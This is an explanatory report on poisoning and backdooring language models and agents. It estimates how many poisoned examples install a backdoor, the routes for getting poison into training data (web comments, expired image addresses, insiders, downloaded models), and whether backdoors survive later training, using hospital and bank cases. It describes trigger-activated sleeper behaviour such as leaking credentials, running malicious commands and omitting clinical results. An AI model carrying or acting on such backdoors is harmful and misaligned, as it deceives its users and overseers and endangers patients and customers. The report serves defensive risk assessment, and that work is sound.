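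A more complicated payload took about ten times as many poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a model that operates a computer to send out the user's credentials once the system date reached a certain year, while still completing the user's task. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common from about 1,000. The share of examples that were poisoned showed no steady relationship with success.

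Near the threshold, how well the backdoor worked depended on chance. Four runs with identical data had almost the same training error, yet their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. So a bank that retrains on suspect data and finds no backdoor can't be sure the next run will be clean.

The number of clean examples also affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. Among models with a working backdoor, 31 of the 36 trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones had a false activation rate of at most 2%. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. An attacker who uses too many poisoned examples therefore risks exposure, but for most organisations it would take a large number to reach that point. At the hospital with 20,000 notes, half of them would have to be poisoned.

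### Subject triggers at a rate of 1%

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, repeated the virtual prompt injection attack on three newer models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They poisoned 520 of 52,000 examples (1%). In one test, the subject was a programming language and the payload was a harmless line of code. The line appeared in 64.5% to 71.5% of answers on that subject and in at most 1.5% of answers on similar subjects. A few hundred examples can therefore tie a specific payload to a whole subject fairly precisely.

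In Li and colleagues' other test, the poison was meant to make answers about Biden negative, but none were. About 70% were positive, compared with at most 0.5% for similar subjects. They suggest that the newer model they used to write the poison may have given it a different tone, or that the same model may have judged tone differently from the one in the original study. Having enough examples therefore does not guarantee the effect the attacker wants.

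Their comparison of attacks also shows that the number of poisoned examples needed for one attack is a poor guide to the number needed for another. With 5,200 poisoned examples and no trigger, the models named a chosen brand in only 4% to 7.4% of answers. Another attack used 31 poisoned examples of a malicious computer command among 156 clean ones, and its success rate ranged from 0% to 90% across five models.

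### How far 250 carries over

Anthropic says it is unclear whether the finding holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, and notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors in code or bypass safety guardrails. Gibberish is about the easiest payload to learn, because the model only has to stop writing sensibly. To hide a poor kidney result, the model has to recognise it, leave it out and still write a good summary. Recommending a loan is simpler, because the output is one of three decisions. The bank's payload may therefore need a number of poisoned examples closer to the counts for German or "Sure", and the hospital's may need closer to the 750 to 1,000 for the hidden computer command.

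If the tenfold gap between simple and complicated payloads in fine-tuning also held in pretraining, a complicated payload would need about 2,500 poisoned documents instead of 250. This is a rough guess, because the fine-tuning studies used different models and settings, and learning rate alone changed the number of poisoned examples needed by more than a factor of four.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* helps to set an upper figure for the number of poisoned documents. Its success rate was about 92% with a poisoned share of 0.1%, which is 100 million tokens, or about 60,000 documents at 1,680 tokens each. A prompt counted as a success if the model ran the malicious command in any of 32 attempts. The success rate was still above zero at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the size of the 250-document budget.

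Post-training requires separate estimates for example answers and for people's comparisons of answers. Example answers can be estimated in the same way as the fine-tuning data above. For comparisons, Clarke and colleagues cite a study by Rando and Tramèr in which a backdoor meant to work on any request failed when less than about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, that threshold would be about 5,000 poisoned comparisons.

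| Stage | Measured | Range to plan for | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 250 documents for gibberish; 100 million tokens for a reliable malicious command | 250 to 60,000 documents | Medical and financial payloads, and models above 13 billion parameters; common names could need more |
| Post-training, example answers | 50 to 90 for simple payloads; 52 to 520 for subjects | 50 to 1,000 examples | That tests on small models apply to a developer's full process |
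| Post-training, comparisons | About 5% for a general backdoor | About 5% of comparisons | That a narrow payload needs as much as a general one |
| Fine-tuning by a hospital or bank | 50 to 90 for simple payloads; 750 to 1,000 for a complicated one | 50 to 1,000 examples; perhaps several thousand if honest examples compete | The clinical and lending payloads, and the upper figure |

An organisation can also use these ranges to estimate how much data it has to check. Suppose the hospital inspects 500 of its 20,000 training notes at random, and the reviewer recognises every poisoned one. If 1,000 notes are poisoned, the sample will contain about 25 of them. If only 50 are poisoned, it will contain one or two on average, with a 28% chance of containing none.

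## Judging whether poisoned data could reach the model

An attacker who has written 250 poisoned documents still has to get them into a model's training data. Most experiments skip this step because the researchers add the poison themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) lists dozens of studies that assume an attacker can change the training data. How hard that is depends on whether the attacker is an outsider who can only publish on the web, handles training data at work, or supplies a model that a hospital or bank downloads.

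### Planting text on the open web

Developers usually build pretraining data from a crawl, a large collection of web pages that software has copied. Open datasets usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive. Developers then extract the text from each page and filter out what they don't want.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often planted text would get through all this. Their attacker posts comments on other people's web pages without knowing which pages a developer will use. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

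P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is captured) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

For the first probability, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. They replaced real comments with poisoned ones in saved copies of these pages, without posting anything on live sites. A standard program for extracting text kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments. The researchers then applied the filters behind Dolma 3, an openly documented training dataset. Rules on features such as length and repetition let 28.8% of the pages through, a check for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality score passed 47.1% of the rest, so 5.5% passed all three filters.

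The filters score whole pages, so a false comment under a good article can pass along with the article. Pages with their original comments survived filtering only slightly more often, at 7.2%. Survival did not rise significantly when an AI model rewrote the false comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters.

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset. Most of those pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

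However, the comparison with the 250-document result makes the attack look easier than it may be. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker needs about 8,400 surviving comments instead of 250. A complicated payload could require even more. This table applies the 0.13% rate to those cases and to the upper planning figure of 60,000 documents.

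| Comments that must survive | Pages to try | Comments posted |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 190,000 | 6,500 |
| 8,400 (as much text as 250 full documents) | 6.5 million | 220,000 |
| 60,000 | 46 million | 1.6 million |

Even these figures leave out some obstacles. The 3.4% counts every page with a comment section, but in a larger sample by the same researchers, only 23% of such pages let people post without an account. An attacker who used only those would have to try about 850,000 pages to get 250 comments through. The estimate also assumes that spam filters and moderators remove nothing. It relies on one set of training filters, while the large AI companies use their own crawlers and filters, which could let through more or less.

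Short comments are also poorly suited to planting the hospital's backdoor. A comment could claim that Tarvexil is safe in kidney failure, but that would be untriggered poisoning. To teach a model to leave a kidney result out of a summary, an attacker would probably need examples that contain both a clinical note and its faulty summary, and few sites would leave those in their comment sections.

### Rewriting and advertisements

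Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training, to improve the writing. Graf and colleagues tested whether four kinds of poison would survive rephrasing, using about 250 to 300 documents for each. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents and a verbatim repetition of the user's question in 1.0%. With harmful requests, the unsafe answer survived in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger, a rare string, in only 6.7%. Claims that one brand or company is better than another survived in 65.3%.

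Rewriting would therefore destroy most copies of the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, since both its trigger and its payload look like noise. It offers much less protection against a context-triggered backdoor. The claim about two brands survived rewriting in about two-thirds of the documents, and it can't be stated without the brands' names, so the rewriting model must have kept them. It would probably keep a drug's name for the same reason.

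Advertisements, another possible way to put text on other people's pages, failed completely. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because an advertisement normally loads only when a browser runs the page's code, which the crawler doesn't do. When the researchers collected 10,000 pages again with software that runs the code, most of the advertisements appeared, but inside separate frames whose contents never became part of the page's text. The small share of slots with readable text held only the advertising network's own suggestions and stray code.

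Graf and colleagues expect comments to pose a greater risk to models in less common languages, because the same number of comments makes up a larger share of the available text. A hospital that works in such a language may be at greater risk than the English figures suggest.

### Wikipedia and expired web addresses

Carlini and colleagues had earlier found two ways an outsider could almost certainly get poisoned data into a dataset. One affects image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses and captions. People who train on such a dataset download the pictures later, when some of the addresses have expired and anyone can buy them. The new owner can serve a different picture under the old caption. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each have hundreds of millions of images.

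To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought some of the expired addresses and logged the requests without supplying any pictures. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy put a chosen picture into the wrong class 60% of the time.

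The other weakness is that developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, which are made on a predictable schedule. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a false edit that is present when a snapshot is made stays in that copy permanently. Still, Wikipedia has few articles about any one drug, so it could hardly supply 250 documents about Tarvexil. It also accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, according to Graf and colleagues.

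Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied, and six added checks that a downloaded file matches the original. Three datasets published after the paper first appeared lacked these checks. They also looked for signs that someone had already used expired addresses to poison two of the ten datasets, and found none.

### Insiders and data suppliers

People who handle training data at work don't have to get past a crawler or a quality filter. With less research to go on than for the web, a hospital or bank has to judge this kind of access mainly from how its own records travel. The usual paths look something like this:

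| Material | Who supplies the input | Where the model's target answer comes from | Who else may handle the training copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | Doctors and nurses | Old summaries, or new ones that clinicians or contractors write for training | The records team; a firm that removes patients' names |
| Labelled images | Imaging staff | Radiologists' reports, or marks that paid labellers draw on the scans | The imaging department; a labelling firm |
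| Claims records | Clinics, repairers and policyholders | The insurer's decision to pay, refuse or investigate | Claims handlers; a firm that processes claims for the insurer |
| Analyst reports | The bank's analysts, or a research firm | A rating, a summary or the later share price | The research firm; the bank's data team |

To plant a backdoor, an insider has to put the trigger and the wrong answer in the same training examples. A clinic that submits claims can put any name into the input, but the insurer determines the answer by deciding whether to pay. A labeller can change the answer, but only in the files they are assigned. The person who prepares the whole training copy of the data has the most useful access, because they can search it for a name and change the answer in every file that contains it.

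This makes a large difference for narrow triggers. A contractor who writes summaries for a random 5% of the hospital's training notes would see about one of the 20 that mention Tarvexil and 20 of the 400 that mention the common drug. Neither number reaches the roughly 50 examples that even simple backdoors have needed. Someone who can edit all the summaries might have enough examples for the common drug, but still not for Tarvexil.

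The chance of catching an insider also depends on whether they change the original record or the copy made for training. Hospital record systems generally log who changed an entry, and a doctor who knows the patient might notice a false one. A training copy is often an ordinary file that several people can edit, and doctors don't use it to treat patients. The hospital can compare copied notes with the originals, but summaries that a contractor wrote for training have no originals, so someone has to check each summary against its note.

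The bank's training data is easier to falsify because a loan decision is a single field. The loan officer with a cousin at Norbeck needs to change about 60 refusals to approvals. But each false approval describes a loan that the bank never paid out, so comparing the training data with the bank's accounts would expose all 60. An insurer can compare its claims decisions with its payments in the same way. If a model learns to predict later share prices from analyst reports, the bank can check those prices against a public source. A rating or summary is much harder to check because it is a matter of opinion.

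Data can also come from outside suppliers. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tests three ways to plant backdoors in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The attacker can poison the fine-tuning data, the environment in which a developer records agents at work to produce training examples, or the model's weights. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, a plain-language account of the study, says that an attacker could poison fine-tuning data by contributing to an open dataset that developers trust. If a hospital adds a public medical dataset to its own notes, everyone who contributed to that dataset becomes one of the hospital's data suppliers. If a bank trains on recordings of an agent processing real invoices, the businesses that wrote the invoices have written part of the training data.

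### Downloaded models

An organisation that uses someone else's finished model depends on everyone who has trained or altered it. This applies to hosted models too, but companies can download open-weight models, whose weights are public, from many different publishers. Kaplan (2026) reports in *The Mole in the Model* that by mid-2025 Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Kaplan says many Western companies run the Chinese models on their own machines to keep their data private. A hospital has the same motive, but running a model locally does not remove a backdoor from its weights.

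Kaplan also needed few resources to make such a model, using a desktop computer to train a tiny open model with half a billion parameters on about 200 invented examples. Half were ordinary conversations about pharmaceuticals, and the other half contained signs of confidential drug research. When a researcher asks for help with such material as part of their normal work, this triggers the model, which is meant to email the data to an outsider and then answer as usual. Kaplan gives no success rate, calls the model deliberately weak, and works for a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents. But about 100 poisoned examples is in line with what the controlled studies of simple payloads needed.

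The method also works on larger models. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada trained five open-weight models with different designs to carry a backdoor triggered by a particular software project. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) backdoored two modern models that write software and run commands. Their attacker alters an open model, publishes it with an innocent description and then has no further control over it. The backdoor worked on up to 96.2% of triggered tasks. It initially made the models worse at ordinary programming, but further training repaired most or all of the damage, and some poisoned models ended up scoring higher on benchmarks than the clean original. A company that chooses among downloads by benchmark score could therefore pick a poisoned one.

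The attacks by Syros and colleagues ran commands on a programmer's computer, and their example trigger was a made-up keyword rather than a clinical or financial term. The study is strong evidence about how an attack could get into an organisation, but weaker evidence about whether an attacker could make a model omit one kidney result.

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without poisoning training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a model, could plant one in a capable agent. Microsoft found that frontier AI agents could detect the edits. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a related Microsoft post, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned models can both let an attacker run commands on the victim's computer.

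Ordinary malware scanning doesn't detect a backdoor in a model's weights. Microsoft explains that an attacker can hide malicious code in a model's files so that it runs when someone loads the model, and a scanner may catch that. A backdoor in the weights contains no such code, only the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model.

So far, these attacks seem to exist only in research. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft has not seen the neuron-editing technique in real use. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. This is some reassurance about the best-known models, which many people examine, but less about an obscure medical version of one, which few people would have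 examined. Semgrep also says there is no reliable way to detect such backdoors.

The publisher therefore matters as much as the name of the model. A copy directly from the original developer exposes the hospital to risk from that developer and its data. A copy that a stranger has fine-tuned for clinical summaries adds risk from the stranger, who could have planted a backdoor with a few hundred examples and a cheap computer. Commercial software can carry the same risk without the hospital knowing, if the vendor built it on a model downloaded from someone else.

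### The most practical route against each target

An attacker's most practical route into a hospital is through a finished model from a supplier, or a product built on one. The likely attackers, an extortionist or a rival drugmaker, would usually want to reach many hospitals, and a supplier can invent as many notes about Tarvexil as the backdoor needs. If the hospital trains on summaries written by a contractor, that contractor is the next concern, particularly when the trigger is a common drug. Web comments are a much smaller concern than either.

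For a bank, an insider is the greater danger when the goal is to get loans approved for one local dealer. An attacker with that goal gains nothing from reaching the thousands of other companies that download a general model, and the model's developer has probably never heard of Norbeck. The loan officer knows the dealer, stands to profit and needs to change only a few dozen decisions. If the attacker wants to steal customer data instead, any bank is a worthwhile target, and poisoning a model that banks download becomes the better route.

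A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, makes its own weights, so a stranger can't hand it a poisoned model. The web is the easiest route to try, because anyone can post comments without bribing or hiring someone. This may also be practical for a crude payload. But a payload as specific as hiding a kidney result could require tens of millions of attempts, and the poison would then have to survive the company's later training. A contractor who writes post-training answers might need 50 to 1,000 examples in exactly the right format. The contractor is the more practical route for a backdoor that specific, provided the examples get past the company's reviewers.

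## Judging whether the backdoor would survive later training

Later stages of training can remove a backdoor because they change the weights that encode it. Whether it survives depends largely on whether the later training examples contradict the behavior the model learned from the poisoned data.

### How later training acts on a backdoor

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, use an approximation for the effect of one step of clean training:

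L_after ≈ L_before − η (b · c)

L is the model's error at producing the payload when the trigger is present, so a strong backdoor has a low L. The learning rate is η. The gradients b and c give how fast the model's error rises as each weight increases, with b calculated from backdoor examples and c from clean ones. A training step on clean examples weakens the backdoor if the dot product b · c is negative, leaves it about the same if b · c is close to zero, and strengthens it if b · c is positive.

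Suppose a hospital receives a model with the Tarvexil backdoor and fine-tunes it on honest notes. The product is negative for notes that mention Tarvexil and have a complete summary. It is probably close to zero for billing letters, because they have little to do with the drug or the omission.

Survival also depends on how firmly the model learned the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of one model for which the product was near zero. After the same clean fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 23% for the version with the weakest backdoor and 95% for the version with the strongest. But the formula covers only a single small step, and the gradients change as training continues, so it can't predict the result of thousands of steps.

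Later training can also bring out a backdoor that earlier tests missed. After pretraining alone, a model only continues text. It may have learned to associate a certain name with a certain command, but it hasn't yet learned to answer requests with commands. The backdoor appears once post-training teaches it to do so.

### The 2024 experiments

Hubinger and colleagues warned in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors can survive later training. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code when a trigger appeared, then gave them safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived training on example answers, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, which targets the unsafe behaviour directly. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, which made the backdoor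 harder to notice.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) note in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* after pretraining, with a large amount of malicious data, which requires access that an outsider who publishes on the web does not have. But a supplier who distributes a finished model has that access, so *Sleeper Agents* remains relevant to an organisation that downloads one.

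Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with example answers and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One backdoor made the model write gibberish, another made it repeat its private instructions, and untriggered poisoning made it favour one product over another or get a fact wrong. The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned, which is 1 million tokens, or about as much text as 600 of the documents Souly and colleagues used.

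The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive. The clean post-training included safe answers to such requests, so it directly countered this behavior, but none of it targeted gibberish produced after a rare string. The trigger still had some effect on the fourth model, which often gave incoherent answers when the trigger appeared.

### A backdoor that survived all of post-training

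*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Hu and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence that a harmful action can survive later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that writes commands for a computer to run. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's website and runs it.

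One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur naturally in a user's request. The test paths did not appear in the poisoned documents, so the models had to respond to the name in new contexts, as a bank's model would have to with the name Norbeck.

The clean post-training had three stages. The models first learned from about 144,000 example answers, roughly half of them about computer commands, and then from about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Finally, they practised 200 automatically checked command-line tasks through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts.

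The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times. The table shows the share of all attempts that contained the payload and the share of prompts that produced it at least once. Each figure is an average over three separately trained models.

| Parameters | File path, single attempt | File path, any of 32 | Rare string, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
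| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The choice between the two measures depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to break into a computer may need only one success in many attempts, so 92.7% is a fair measure of that danger. A hospital usually summarises each note once, so the single-attempt rate of 50.9% is the better guide there.

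The backdoor emerged during post-training. In the largest models, the single-attempt rate for the file path was 3.8% after pretraining and 48.7% after training on example answers. The two later stages hardly changed this rate. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never produced the payload without the trigger.

Results varied a lot between runs. With the file path as the trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% on the 32-attempt measure. The style of the poisoned documents mattered even more. In the largest models, one style gave 92.7% and a second gave 3.2%, with the same trigger, payload and share of poisoned data.

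The attack was much weaker with less poison. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts within 32 attempts and 0.07% in a single attempt. Those rates come from one run of a 4-billion-parameter model. A run with 50,000 documents did slightly worse, at 0.8% within 32 attempts, so chance probably accounts for much of the difference. The payload never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, which suggests that this weak backdoor was real.

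With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs, including one that used a 4-billion-parameter model and the file path as the trigger. The same number of documents had been enough for a gibberish payload.

Hu and colleagues also used shorter documents than Souly and colleagues, about 200 tokens each, so their 0.1% was roughly 500,000 documents. The earlier planning figure of 60,000 assumed documents of 1,680 tokens. If the number of documents matters more than the amount of text, the upper figure for pretraining should be closer to 500,000.

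### Planted preferences that faded

Graf and colleagues estimated how often planted comments reach the training data. They also trained models on such text, and their results look much better for defenders. Their poison had no trigger and favoured one company over a competitor (Pfizer over Moderna, Boeing over Airbus, or Citroen over Renault). The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the clean post-training consisted of example answers about safety and general chat.

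The researchers tested each model by giving it a question and two answers that differed only in which company they favoured, then recording which answer the model rated as more likely. A clean model chose the attacker's company slightly more than half the time. The table shows how many percentage points 0.1% poison added to that figure.

| Parameters | Added after pretraining | Added after post-training | Share of the effect left |
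|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining planted the preference about equally well in models of every size, but post-training removed more of it from the larger ones. Differences of a few points may be noise, because at 1.3 billion parameters a tenth of the poison left a slightly larger effect (3.3 points) than the full amount.

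### Why the results differ

Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command, which a model can memorise as a unit and link to a name. Ordinary post-training probably does little to weaken that link, because few clean examples are likely to pair the name with a different response. A preference between two companies affects the wording of many possible answers, so examples of careful, balanced answers could weaken it even if they mention neither company. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

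The measures also make the gap look wider than it is. Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works magnifies a weak backdoor. In the 0.6-billion-parameter models, the success rate was 13.1% on that measure but 0.7% on single attempts. Graf and colleagues recorded only which of two prepared answers a model gave the higher probability, not what it would write. A shift of 2.6 points might make no visible difference to users.

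Survival increased with model size in one study and decreased in the other, but the largest model Graf and colleagues trained was smaller than the middle size Hu and colleagues used. Where the sizes overlap, from 0.6 to 1.3 billion parameters, both studies found small effects after post-training if the command is measured by single attempts. Neither trend can safely be extrapolated to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

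The type of payload doesn't fully explain survival either, because the product preferences in the study by Zhang and colleagues did survive. Graf and colleagues took their three pairs of companies from that study's examples, but used different post-training data and smaller models. A diffuse preference that fades under one developer's post-training can therefore persist under another's.

### Backdoors planted after pretraining

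The order of the later stages matters too. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in the example answers that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusals (2%) made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training then cut that rate to almost zero in all four models tested, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Both DPO and PPO had this effect. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a separate model, trained on people's comparisons, scores the answers.

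Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the training had switched the backdoor off rather than removed it. When they poisoned 0.5% of the refusals and also 1% of the comparisons used for DPO, the smallest model complied with every triggered request. This is weak evidence that the original backdoor came back, since poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons alone produced 92.8% compliance. The PPO results are stronger evidence, because poisoned comparisons alone had almost no effect, even at 5%, but brought out the backdoor in the larger models when the refusals had also been poisoned.

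The 92.8% result also changes the estimate for poisoning comparisons. The earlier figure of about 5% came from reinforcement learning, so a developer that uses DPO should plan for 1% to 2% instead.

The clean comparisons in this study were about harmful requests, so they trained the model directly against the payload, as in the attack that failed for Zhang and colleagues. Later training on something else may weaken a backdoor much less. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) poisoned 10 of 1,000 fine-tuning examples so that a model would recommend an invented textbook to people asking how to study organic chemistry. The trigger was the subject of the question, as it could be in a model used by a hospital. The model recommended the book in 81% of its answers to such questions, and in 80% after further fine-tuning on clean data. In a smaller model, DPO on mathematics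 problems reduced the rate from 60% to 51%, but the model also got worse at mathematics.

Clean training on the same kind of task can weaken a backdoor more. Zhan and colleagues studied agents that repair software, in which a rare comment in the code made the agent send out a file of passwords. The attacker supplied the finished model, and the developer fine-tuned it on 5,000 clean recordings of agents at work. The attack worked on all 100 test cases before this fine-tuning. Afterwards it worked on 8%, 20% and 7% for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on further clean tasks left these rates at 7%, 20% and 8%.

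Those figures are for an attacker who made no special effort to preserve the backdoor. When Zhan and colleagues prepared the 7-billion-parameter model to withstand later training, the backdoor still worked in 74% of cases after the same fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. They did this without access to the developer's data.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning intended to displace an unknown backdoor erased only about 56% of the backdoors tested. An organisation therefore shouldn't expect routine fine-tuning to remove a backdoor by accident.

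### A backdoor planted in pretraining

A hospital or bank should assume that the developer's post-training lowers the risk from poisoned web text but does not remove it. Post-training probably protects most against payloads that developers deliberately train against, such as compliance with harmful requests, and least against narrow errors that no developer has anticipated, such as leaving a kidney result out of notes about one drug.

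The bank's backdoor looks more likely to survive than the hospital's. It resembles the file-path attack because it ties a short, fixed output, "Recommend approval", to a company's name. If it worked at that attack's single-attempt rate of 50.9%, the bank would wrongly recommend about six of the 12 unaffordable Norbeck loans each year. The hospital's backdoor has to leave a kidney result out of a different summary each time, and Hu and colleagues say it is still unknown whether an attacker can plant that kind of behaviour as durably.

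Both cases would also require a lot of poisoned data. Harmful actions had high success rates only with about 500,000 poisoned documents, and few attackers would produce that many for one drug or one equipment dealer. A backdoor that produces gibberish is a more realistic worry, since it survived post-training with far less poisoned data, but staff would notice it immediately.

Any fine-tuning by the hospital or bank adds some protection if its clean examples contain the trigger. The hospital's fine-tuning would therefore protect much more against a backdoor triggered by the common drug than against one triggered by Tarvexil.

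### A backdoor planted in the final fine-tuning

If a contractor or loan officer poisons the organisation's own fine-tuning data, there may be no later training. The success rates researchers measure immediately after fine-tuning then apply in full, and an assessor should assume such a backdoor survives.

Regular retraining may not remove the backdoor. If the hospital starts again each year from the original model but keeps last year's notes in the training set, it plants the backdoor again. Chaudhari and colleagues tested something similar by continuing to train their poisoned model on a mixture of new clean data and the original poisoned set. The attack's success rate was 83% afterward, compared with 81% before.

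Training the current model further on only new, honest notes could weaken the backdoor if enough of them mention the trigger. This might help the bank more than the hospital. After Norbeck customers default and the bank loses money on their loans, it can add their applications to the training set with refusal as the correct answer, which directly contradicts the backdoor.

A backdoored model from a supplier falls between the two cases, because the hospital's fine-tuning comes after the attack. If fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's success rate from 95% to 7%, the model would hide kidney results in seven of every 100 Tarvexil notes instead of 95. But the backdoor would be harder to find. A tester who happened to pick Tarvexil would have a 95% chance of seeing the failure in a single note before the fine-tuning, but would need 42 notes for the same chance afterwards.

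## Weighing the medical evidence

Most of the experiments so far used general models and general text, so a hospital also needs to know what researchers have found with medical ones. The studies it is likely to come across tested different things. BadCLM, the attacks in the SCOUT paper and the chest X-ray test in the BadToken paper planted backdoors that need a trigger. A study in *Nature Communications* and another in *Nature Medicine* used untriggered poisoning, which made models give harmful answers about a subject to everyone. An analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* describes possible attacks on hospitals but includes no experiments.

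### A rare string in intensive-care notes

BadCLM attacks a model that reads a patient's clinical notes and predicts whether the patient will die in hospital. The notes come from MIMIC-III, a public database of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients treated at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. According to Lyu (2025) in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, the attacker inserts a short string of letters into some of the notes, changes the recorded outcome for those patients, and trains the model on a mixture of altered and unaltered notes.

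The attacker also changes the training method. Language models use a mechanism called attention to set how much each word affects the model's reading of the others. BadCLM trains parts of this mechanism to concentrate on the trigger, which strengthens the link between the trigger and the payload. Someone who can only slip examples into a hospital's data cannot do this. BadCLM is therefore better evidence of what the supplier of a finished model could do than of what a contractor or member of staff could do.

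The study also provides little evidence about context-triggered backdoors, because its triggers are strings that somebody has to put into the patient's notes. One of them, "cf", is also the usual abbreviation for cystic fibrosis. In a hospital that treats many patients with that disease, ordinary notes could set off the backdoor by accident if the model ignores capitalization, and staff might then notice it.

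### Ordinary medical words as triggers

*SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the hospital case because its triggers are words that patients and doctors already use. The paper presents a defence and new attacks to test it on. In one attack, the word "fever" makes a model diagnose hypertension (high blood pressure), which might benefit a drug company. In another, words about eyesight make a medical chatbot recommend a particular provider and add a link for booking an appointment.

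The fever attack targeted three small models fine-tuned to sort symptom descriptions into 22 conditions. It poisoned 5%, 8% or 10% of the training examples, and the results are averages over five runs.

| Model | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary test data |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 94.2% | 78.8% |
| MobileBERT | 95.8% | 80.6% |
| RoBERTa-tiny | 68.8% | 88.4% |

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the paper gives none for the same models trained on clean data. "Fever" also occurs naturally in descriptions of many illnesses, and if the backdoor fires on those descriptions in the ordinary test data, each one counts as an error. Consistent with this, the two models with the most reliable backdoors had the lowest accuracy. When the researchers removed suspect examples and retrained the models, DistilBERT's accuracy rose to 93.9%, which suggests that the poisoned data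 had lowered it a lot. But the other two models became slightly less accurate.

A hospital would probably notice this backdoor soon. Fever is a common symptom and high blood pressure doesn't explain it, so the model would repeatedly make an obvious mistake.

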